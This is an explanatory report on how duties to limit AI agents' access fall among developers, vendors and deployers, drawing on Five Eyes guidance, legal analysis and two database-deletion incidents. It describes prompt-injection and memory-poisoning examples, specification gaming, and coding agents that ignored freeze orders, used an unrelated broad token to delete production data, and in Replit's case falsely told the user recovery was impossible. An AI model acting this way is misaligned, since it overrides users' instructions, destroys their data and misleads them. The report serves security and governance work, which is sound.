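# Who must limit what AI agents can access and do: the duties of AI developers and software vendors

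## What an agent's access consists of, and who can limit it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human input between steps. A chatbot answers questions with text, while an agent built on the same model can also send an email, change a file or pay for a hotel room if someone has connected it to an email account, a disk or a payment card. These connections are the agent's access, and they limit the damage it can do, whether the cause is a mistake, a badly worded request or an attacker. Several companies are usually involved in granting this access. One trained the model, another may sell the agent, and a third deploys it. Legislators, courts and cybersecurity agencies are still working out which of these companies must limit the agent's access, and who is liable for the damage if none of them does.

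In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a calendar, and the environment is the place where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a technology report from the United Nations University, adds the platform, the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent. Different companies may own these parts, so one company may be unable to set a limit that another could set easily.

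### From an instruction to a booking

Take an agent that reads a user's email and books travel. The user asks it to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon and mentions that the dates are in an email from the organiser.

The harness combines this request with its standing instructions and a list of tools, such as "search inbox", "send message", "search flights" and "make booking", and passes it all to the model. The model cannot open an inbox itself. It produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, and the harness carries out or refuses that request. Most technical limits on agents apply between the request and its execution. At this point the harness can check permissions, which are rules about which actions an agent may take on which resources. In Anthropic's apps, for example, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude may read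 a calendar freely but needs approval before it sends an invitation.

To search the inbox, the harness needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves to the mail provider that the request is authorized. A token may allow only reading, or it may also allow sending and deleting. The mail provider will refuse any deletion requested with a read-only token, so this limit holds even if the model misbehaves. A short-lived credential leaves a thief who copies it little time to use it.

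The airline asks for a passport number, and the user keeps a scan of the passport on a laptop. An agent that runs with the user's rights can read the scan, along with the tax returns and client contracts on the same disk. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Here it might contain only the folder that holds the scan.

Then the agent goes online to compare fares. An allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions, could limit it to the mail provider and a few booking sites. Without one, the agent can open any web address, including an attacker's. Just opening a page can leak data, because the agent can include the passport number in the address it requests.

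An agent's memory and its ability to start other agents are also kinds of access, but they are easier to overlook. Memory carries text from one session into the next, such as a note that the user prefers aisle seats. Liu warns of memory poisoning, in which someone alters stored material and so changes what the agent does later. A planted note to "always book through this agency" could affect every future trip. The agent may also start other agents, such as one to look at flights and another to look at hotels. If both inherit all its credentials, the hotel agent can read the user's mail, although it needs only a city and two dates.

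Under the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists formulated decades before language models existed, a program gets only the access its present task needs. For the Lisbon trip, that would mean read access to the inbox (ideally only to the organiser's messages), one folder, a few websites and a payment method with a spending limit. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish an agent's affordances (the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer) from its permissions (the authorisations to use them). They recommend first asking whether the task requires an affordance, and only then restricting the permissions. If no trip requires deleting mail, a vendor does better to leave out the delete tool than to write a rule against using it, because someone could misconfigure the rule.

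The word "present" in the definition is awkward because the user's needs change. The user may want the agent to answer the organiser tomorrow and clear out old newsletters the day after. A vendor that doesn't want to interrupt customers with new access requests therefore has a reason to ask for every permission on the first day.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The inbox might also hold a message from a stranger telling the agent to forward the last ten emails to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider gets an agent to follow instructions by placing them in material it reads. The stranger can do this without a password, using only the user's email address.

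David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never treats the contents of the form as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from a single run of text that includes both the user's request and the stranger's line. Training and filters make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to stop it completely, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

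A confused deputy is a program with broad access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at the computer timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler could also write to the company's billing file, which users could not. In the version in UT Austin's lecture slides, *Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allows the write because the compiler has permission, and the compiler overwrites the billing data. The permission check worked as intended, but the compiler held one authority from the user and another from the administrator, and nothing tied each write to the right one. The remedy on the slides is a "capability", a handle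 to one specific file. For the travel agent, a comparable remedy would be to replace a stored credit card with a payment token good for a single booking up to a fixed sum.

David C judges how bad an injection can get by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The article also cites a rule from an online exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Strangers may not spend the user's money, so an agent reading strangers' mail should not be able to spend it either. But the conference organiser is also a stranger, so under a strict reading of the rule, the agent could not go straight from the organiser's email to a paid booking.

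Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is more permissive. It lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Meta would require supervision, such as a human's approval, for an agent that needs all three. The Lisbon agent has all three, since it reads mail from anyone, sees a private inbox and makes purchases. For a similar travel assistant, Meta proposes that the user confirm every reservation or deposit and that the agent visit only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself.

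Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. This last gap is serious because the scheme relies heavily on user confirmation. Anthropic likewise reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

### Who holds which controls

The AI developer trains the model. The software vendor sells or publishes the agent product, or the platform on which an agent acts, and may be the same company as the developer. The deployer, called the "operator" in some guidance, is the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own systems. The user gives the instructions. An outsider is anyone else whom the agent's actions may harm. In the travel example, the deployer is the user's employer, and the mail provider and the airline count as platform vendors.

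| Access point | In the travel example | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Searching mail, sending it, booking | The agent's vendor chooses which tools to include; deployer and user can switch off those the vendor makes optional |
| Credentials | Mailbox token, payment card | The mail provider decides how finely to divide access; deployer or user grants the token |
| Files | Passport scan, rest of the disk | The agent's vendor builds the sandbox; the deployer picks the machine and folders |
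| Network | Booking sites, any other address | The agent's vendor can ship an allowlist; the deployer can block traffic on its own network |
| Memory | Seat preference, planted notes | The agent's vendor decides what the agent stores and whether the user can inspect or delete it |
| Other agents | Flight and hotel searchers | The agent's vendor decides what they inherit; the deployer can cap their rights in its own systems |

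A company that only trains the model controls none of these points directly. It can train the model to recognise injections and to pause when in doubt, which makes misuse less likely but does not reduce the agent's access. Deployers and users can limit access directly, but only through the settings that vendors have built. If the mail provider offers only a single token for reading, sending and deleting, the user cannot give an agent read-only access.

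People affected by someone else's agent have no settings for limiting it. In August 2026, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. That customer had not chosen the agent or agreed to anyone's terms. The booking system was the last place where someone could have stopped the change, but it let one customer's assistant alter another customer's place on the waiting list.

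Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that responsibility in such a chain of parties passes downstream, because whoever receives something is free to refuse it and is therefore responsible for accepting it. The harness need not act on the model's output, and the user need not use the agent at all, so the user bears the final responsibility for relying on the whole chain. Burgess notes that terms and conditions also pass risk downstream, often through an agreement the user has long forgotten.

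This account helps identify who could have said no, but using it to allocate duties asks a lot of the user, who sees neither the stranger's hidden line nor the scope of the token. The freedom to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot see what is being offered. Burgess allows for this objection, saying that one must ask whether the provider promised reasonable safeguards and kept them, and that proof of negligent policies could shift the blame.

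### Where duties come from

A duty to limit access can have four sources. The weakest is voluntary guidance, which a government agency or standards body publishes and nobody has to follow. One example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote. The second source is contract. A vendor can promise its customers certain protections, or make them accept the risk, but a contract generally binds only its parties and is of little help to the person on the gym's waiting list.

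Regulation applies regardless of the contract's terms. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53, which gives developers of the most advanced models duties concerning "critical safety incidents", including loss of control over an AI system. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Both concern much more serious events than a token that grants too much access to a mailbox. The fourth source, liability for harm, applies after the damage is done, when a court orders whoever caused it to pay. It can protect outsiders who have no contract with anyone involved, for example through a claim of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

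Guidance can gain force through the other three. In procurement, for example, a large buyer can make following the advice a condition of sale. The US government did this for ordinary software. A 2022 policy required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation of secure development practices from software producers before using certain third-party products. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the form used. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ended the requirement in January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB's director called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set its own. Agencies may still demand the form, or require by contract that a producer supply a list of its software's components.

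Liu wants public buyers to use the same lever on agents and to require more assurance about the harness where the risk is greater. Vendors can document which tools the harness makes available, which actions need approval and how they scope credentials. A purchasing department can check these details before it signs a contract, but it cannot check how a model will behave in future.

Published guidance can also matter in court. In a negligence case, the standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable company in the defendant's position, and guidance can serve as evidence of it. A claimant can use the guidance to argue that the industry knew of a danger and had a precaution available, and a vendor that followed it can cite it in defence. Guidance rarely decides a case by itself, but a vendor that sold the travel agent with full rights over the mailbox, after several governments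 had advised against broad access, would have to justify that decision.

### The "secure by design" campaign

The idea that software makers should carry more of the burden of security is older than today's AI agents. Manufacturers had long sold products, fixed flaws found later, and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. In March 2023 the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that broke with this practice. SecurityWeek reported that the strategy would shift legal liability onto software makers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated the strategy's sentence "Today, end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

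In April 2023, ten agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, whose first principle is that the burden of security should not fall solely on the customer. "Secure by design" means that the manufacturer builds in protection from the start. "Secure by default" means that the product comes with its safer settings on, at no extra charge, and the customer must act to loosen them. The agencies compared this to the seatbelts in every new car. By that standard, the travel agent would come with sending and paying switched off, and would warn any user who turned them on. The agencies conceded that these practices might raise development costs, but expected savings on maintenance and patches. Their recommended techniques included narrow user privileges and sandboxing, which both apply directly to agents.

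Compliance with the Secure by Design campaign was voluntary, but the campaign grew. Eight more agencies joined for an updated guide in October 2023, including the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which announced the guide in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). About 300 companies had signed a voluntary pledge by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Those officials, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left during a round of government cuts. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles.

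The legal half of the programme fared worse. President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 is about three pages long, compared with roughly 34 for its predecessor. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that the strategy contains no new regulation and no added liability for American companies.

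## The joint guidance of five countries' cybersecurity agencies, May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is voluntary guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry on building, buying and running AI agents. It covers agents from initial design to daily operation. Six agencies wrote it and published it on 1 May 2026: the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Canada's Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two from the United States, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

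The agencies address developers, vendors and operators (their word for deployers) but do not define these roles. Some of their advice to developers is about training a model and some is about building an agent around it, so "developer" may mean the company that trains the model, the company that builds the agent, or both.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies group the risks into five categories and give a hypothetical example of each. One category is privilege risk, which arises when an agent has more access than it needs. Examples include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies' main example is a procurement agent, described next.

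Design and configuration risk comes from how a system is set up. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time. This agent is poorly separated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them, taking data and manipulating payments.

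To illustrate behavioural risk, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. The example is odd, because the agent did what someone asked and the fault lay in its access. A better example comes slightly later in the guidance, where an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid reboots. This is called specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Narrower access would help in both cases, because the first agent doesn't need to write to the logs and the second doesn't need to change the update settings.

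Structural risk arises from the connections between agents and tools. The agencies give a hypothetical example of a system with separate agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out tasks. A small flaw in their coordination makes them plan the same work repeatedly and pass each other unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious tool whose output contains harmful instructions. These compromise another agent, and sensitive documents leak. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, notes that an agent with few permissions can affect one with many if the second takes the first one's output as its input. An organisation that has restricted one agent may therefore still be exposed through another.

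The last kind is accountability risk. For example, several agents together approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error, because each agent acted within its own limited scope and the logs are scattered. This is also a legal problem, since anyone who sues over a wrong payment will usually have to show whose failure caused it.

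### The procurement agent, step by step

An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It evaluates these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to act on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

Then an attacker compromises a minor, seemingly low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and through it inherits the agent's privileges. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. This is the confused deputy problem from the Tymshare story. No alert goes off, and the audit log shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so the people who read it have little reason to be suspicious and discover the fraud late.

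The agencies' recommendations could have interrupted this sequence at several points. The organisation could have let the agent read contracts but not edit them. It could have used only tools on a list of approved versions, and checked those versions regularly. A central service could have checked each request, with a separate credential for each payment. A person could have approved each payment. This approval would still work if the attacker got past the other precautions, provided the person checked the payment against something other than the agent's account of it.

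The deploying organisation makes every mistake in this example. It also does so in the support agent and patch agent examples, where "the organisation" again grants the broad access. None of the agencies' five cases involves a vendor whose product requires full access to the finance system to run. If the procurement agent had been such a product, its buyer could have rejected it but could not have limited its access.

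### Who should do what, and when

The agencies recommend many actions for vendors and developers. They arrange these recommendations by stage, name a main audience for each stage, and suggest how the other parties might use the advice.

| Stage | Main audience | Recommendations that bear on access | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity; limit permissions to approved tasks; build in points where a human can intervene | Vendors and operators may consult the advice when sourcing agents |
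| Development | Developers and vendors | Test for loopholes; build in safe failure; allow only approved tools; stop agents from changing their own privileges | Operators may consult it when choosing agents |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with little access and expand it in phases; isolate high-risk agents; set the agent to stop when a situation is uncertain | Developers should check that their products can support this |
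| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor and log actions; require human approval for high-impact ones; issue powerful credentials only at the moment of use | Developers should check that their products can support this |

None of the four stages belongs to operators alone, and vendors are part of the main audience for three of them. But for deployment and operation, the agencies mostly do not specify which recommendations are for the vendor and which are for the operator, although the nature of the task often makes this clear.

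Only an agent's maker can perform some tasks. For example, if a product runs under the user's account, the customer may have no way to give the agent a separate identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore ask developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and to refuse any agent that is missing from a trusted register. They also want makers to provide logs by default, a way to interrupt the agent while it works, and a way to return it to an earlier version that behaved well. When one agent delegates work to another, the delegation should expire. Because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, the agencies recommend describing tools in a standard format without persuasive language.

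Makers should also ensure that the agent fails safely. During development, this means using "fail-safe defaults" and containment that limits the damage from unexpected behaviour. At deployment, it means setting the agent to stop in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a human reviewer. For example, a procurement agent might hold an invoice because the supplier's bank details had changed since the last one. But this works only if the system detects the uncertainty, and the attacker in the agencies' example sends requests that look legitimate. A fixed rule is more dependable here, and the agencies recommend one in which designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

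The guidance uses "Secure by default" more narrowly than the 2023 campaign did, as the heading for its deployment advice on safe failure. The agencies recommend that an agent stop when in doubt, handle errors well and keep partly working if some functions fail. They do not ask vendors to ship agents with the ability to pay, send or delete switched off. The closest they come is a line in the appendix about building applications with "safe defaults".

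Customers have to supply the knowledge of their own systems, because only they can judge what an attacker could reach from the finance department's network, which records they must not lose, and who is available to approve a payment at night. But an organisation should first ask whether it needs an agent at all. The agencies point out that simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. The trade magazine ITPro highlighted this advice in *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* and connected it with an agent that had recently deleted the production database of a startup, PocketOS.

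*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for least privilege more sharply. Agent developers fit permissions to the current task and build the checks that run before the agent uses a tool. Deployers decide when the agent must seek new authorisation and keep it from running with excessive rights on the host machine. Cloud platforms provide the isolated environments that deployers need to enforce these limits. The Five Eyes agencies do not address cloud platforms as a separate group, although an operator that rents computing power can isolate an agent only with what the platform offers.

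### The strongest advice

In their introduction, the agencies tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In their conclusion, they advise planning for unexpected behaviour and putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

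Under that last preference, an agent might draft payments for a clerk to release in the morning. This is slower than paying at once, but the clerk can cancel a wrong draft. A vendor can build the same preference into a product, for example by making "delete" move files to a folder from which the customer can recover them. The customer gives up some speed and storage, but a mistake then takes an afternoon to fix instead of destroying a database.

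The limit to low-risk tasks is harder to apply, because the agencies never define "low-risk". Taken literally, their advice would exclude most email assistants, as well as the travel agent from the previous section, which reads a private inbox. Yet when the agencies discuss an email assistant, they object to its write access to every inbox, not to its existence. They also prescribe controls for "high-stakes actions", including requiring several agents to agree and a human to approve. An organisation that kept its agents to low-risk tasks would rarely need these controls.

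In their recommendations for operation, the agencies propose a more workable test, which classifies an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The test applies to each action separately, so it can treat actions within one task differently. Arranging a trip, for example, includes a harmless search for flights and a payment that the airline may not refund. Under this test, the agent could search on its own but would need approval to pay.

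### Voluntary advice and divided responsibility

In its press release, NSA (2026) said only that organisations using agents "are encouraged" to adopt the measures. In the guidance's disclaimer, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the material as general, warn against treating it as legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

If someone harmed by an agent cited the guidance in court as evidence of the standard of care, the vendor could point to this disclaimer. The claimant could answer that the disclaimer protects the agencies, and that the vendor still had a public warning from six of them. Buyers may start holding vendors to the guidance before judges do. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the research firm Forrester expects public and private organisations to adopt the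 guidance, as they did the Essential Eight, an earlier set of Australian security measures. Forrester has an interest in this prediction because AEGIS is its own framework for putting such advice into practice.

The guidance leaves a more serious gap when vendor and customer both fall short. Suppose the vendor of the procurement agent supplies a single credential that covers both reading and paying, and the customer could have required approval for each payment but did not. Both have ignored recommendations, and each can blame the other. The agencies tell vendors and operators to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors, but they don't say how to share the loss or whose duty takes priority. In practice the contract will probably decide, and the vendor usually writes it. The agencies also don't discuss the supplier whose contract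 the attacker altered, who signed neither company's policy.

A companion article by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reprinted in New Business, goes a little further. It says humans remain accountable for deploying an agent, the access they grant it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people also need the power and the incentive to intervene. This is good advice for assigning responsibility within an organisation, but it does not settle disputes between organisations.

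### Why commercial products pull the other way

Forrester contrasted the agencies' caution with the "move fast, break things" culture of Silicon Valley. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported in *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* that, according to the guidance, most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. But in the guidance, the agencies write only that organisations "often grant permissions too broadly" during design, and they give no figures.

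Vendors have a commercial reason to give agents broad access by default. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes such defaults to the value of flexible execution, which tempts developers to give agents a large set of tools and credentials at the start. A customer trying out a new agent will notice a refused request at once, while excess access may cause no trouble for years. In their procurement example, the agencies attribute the wish to "reduce friction" to the customer, but a vendor competing for that customer has the same motive.

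A vendor that wants an agent to use less access has to offer it less, because some agents will often pick a powerful tool if it is available, even when no attacker is involved. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, although a tool with lower privileges would have been enough.

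Removing tools is only the coarsest way to do this. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes five levels at which someone can apply least privilege, and all of them matter for the procurement agent. At the tool inventory level, the vendor decides whether the agent has a payment tool at all. At the invocation level, the harness checks whether the current step requires a payment. The argument level covers the payment's details, such as the recipient and the amount. The data level limits what comes back, so that a query about one invoice does not return the supplier's whole bank record. At the delegation level, a helper agent receives only the authority its subtask requires. A product that only lets customers switch the payment tool on or off leaves the other four levels unprotected.

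Buyers need to know such details before they choose an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, has entries for whether each agent runs in a virtual machine or locally, which safeguards it has, and whether its safety evaluations cover the agent or only the model. The agencies tell operators to consult the design and development advice when sourcing agents, but operators can apply that advice only if vendors disclose this information.

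### The case for existing security practice

The agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. Organisations can therefore apply familiar principles, such as overlapping layers of defence, control over identities and access, continuous monitoring and plans for responding to incidents. The UK centre's companion article likewise lists access control, supply chain risk and accountability among the concerns that "are not new".

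This approach makes sense because companies already employ people who manage access rights, and auditors know how to check their work. A separate regime for AI would take years to build and might leave agents outside the controls that cover everything else. *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, an article in the trade publication IDM, describes how the Australian Signals Directorate has instead been adding AI controls to its general Information Security Manual, including fine-grained permissions in December 2025 and accountability for boards and executives in March 2026. The directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends keeping a register of AI agents that lists each agent's owner, credentials, tools and permissions. It also recommends limiting a tool to what both the user's rights and the agent's own task allow. Under that rule, an employee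 who is not allowed to approve payments could not get the procurement agent to approve one.

Agents may make least privilege easier to achieve. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that Saltzer and Schroeder called for it in 1975, but that companies settled for permissions by job role because no one could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent receives its task as machine-readable text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when the task arrives. The evaluation found this feasible. It also notes that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, which should remain true as models become more capable. The method's weakness is its reliance on the task text. *Authorization Architectures* notes of a similar method that a task description can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more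 access than the user intended.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, objects that least privilege is insufficient for agents even when applied well. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can miss what they allow in combination. For example, an agent might read a document, rewrite it and start a workflow that sends it on, and each step might look harmless. An agent can also lack access to sensitive data but have the authority to approve someone else's access. Its reach then depends on the other agents it can influence. The agencies' own procurement case fits this description, because other agents act on what the procurement agent tells them, and a list of its permissions would not show that.

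*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the classical principles of access control still apply but need restating for programs that write their own behaviour. A grant should specify the effects an agent may bring about in a task, because a list of tools gives little information about consequences. Material an agent reads can inform it but never give it authority. An agent that delegates can pass on only part of its rights. An organisation could add these rules to an existing framework, but it would need software that many existing systems lack.

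The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for humans does not always work for agents, that existing threat frameworks may miss some attacks, and that current evaluation methods only partly reflect real conditions. They recommend checking each component and also studying the whole system of people, agents and tools for dangerous interactions.

The agencies' argument concerns only how an organisation should run its security, and it leaves open whether the law should impose duties on makers. A vendor can learn from existing practice how to divide a credential into narrower ones, but that practice gives a vendor that profits from broad access no new reason to do so.

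### "Low-risk tasks only" in late 2026

The phrase was already out of date as a description of how organisations use agents when the guidance was published. The agencies begin the guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

The agencies have since given mixed advice on using AI for sensitive work. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the same six agencies, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), urged organisations to integrate AI tools into their security operations, because attackers were already using AI to move faster. The statement covered AI tools in general, not only agents, but security operations are sensitive work. In July, after an OpenAI test in which models broke into another company's systems, ASD called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. According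 to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), ASD advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. Yet the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition last modified on 10 September, still limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

The two positions are compatible if low-risk work is a starting point. In *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman interprets the guidance as having organisations begin with lower-risk tasks and expand autonomy only as their controls mature. ASD's September manual supports this reading, since it recommends human approval before an AI application executes "sensitive or high-impact actions", which would be unnecessary if agents were never used for such actions.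 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK centre's interim advice of August also relies on sandboxing, oversight and tightly controlled access.

A vendor therefore needs to do more than warn its customers. A company that sells an agent able to move money knows that some customers will let it do so, whatever the documentation recommends. The agencies' more specific advice on separate identities, narrow credentials, approval rules and reversible actions still applies to those customers, but they can follow much of it only if the vendor has built the necessary features into the product.

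## Coding agents that deleted companies' production databases

A coding agent writes software and often runs it too, which can give it access to a company's databases. Companies normally keep a production database, which holds the live records customers depend on, and at least one separate development or staging database, where programmers can test changes without putting those records at risk. Coding agents deleted the production databases of two small companies, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026, although nobody had asked them to. Both companies recovered their data. The cases are unusually well documented because the companies' owners published detailed complaints and the vendors answered in public.

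### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which people build apps by describing what they want to an agent, a practice called "vibe coding". It also hosts the apps and their databases. Replit's website called the platform "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours over nine days using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts.

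Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, eleven times in capital letters by SaaStr's count. But the agent had direct access to the production database, because Replit's apps then used a single database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

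The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, according to The Stack, but SaaStr reported that the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on records that Replit could still restore.

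Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the company was at fault, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible".

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

In the Replit case, one company supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, while the 2026 case involved several companies. PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, used the agent in the code editor Cursor. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted PocketOS's database.

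On Friday 24 April the agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the project's rules prohibited guessing, and that Cursor's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

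PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the whole Railway account. The deletion also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

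Railway recovered the data on Sunday. According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. For more than 30 hours, Crane did not know whether his data still existed, and nobody at Railway could tell him.

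Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each was "effectively root", meaning that it allowed everything. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. A token limited to staging would not have worked on the production volume. But these limits control where a token works, not which actions it allows, so Crane's complaint that he could not create a token just for domains may still hold. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

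News reports emphasized the agents' "confessions". Cursor's agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and Replit's wrote that it had panicked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that a model produces such statements from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, so they are weak evidence of why the agents acted. The command sent to Railway is better evidence, since Crane and Abdelwahab both published it and their versions match.

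### Why an instruction is not a permission

Both customers had given their agents rules that should have prevented the deletion. But an instruction in a prompt is only part of the model's input. It makes some outputs less likely, perhaps very reliably, but doesn't block any of them. Permissions are enforced by software outside the model, which can refuse a request regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

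Lemkin's freeze existed only in his conversation with the agent. The database had no setting for it, and the agent had permission to delete records, so the database accepted its command. Repeating the warning eleven times may have influenced the model, but it did not change the agent's permissions. Railway's API likewise received a delete command with a valid token, and it had no access to PocketOS's rule against guessing.

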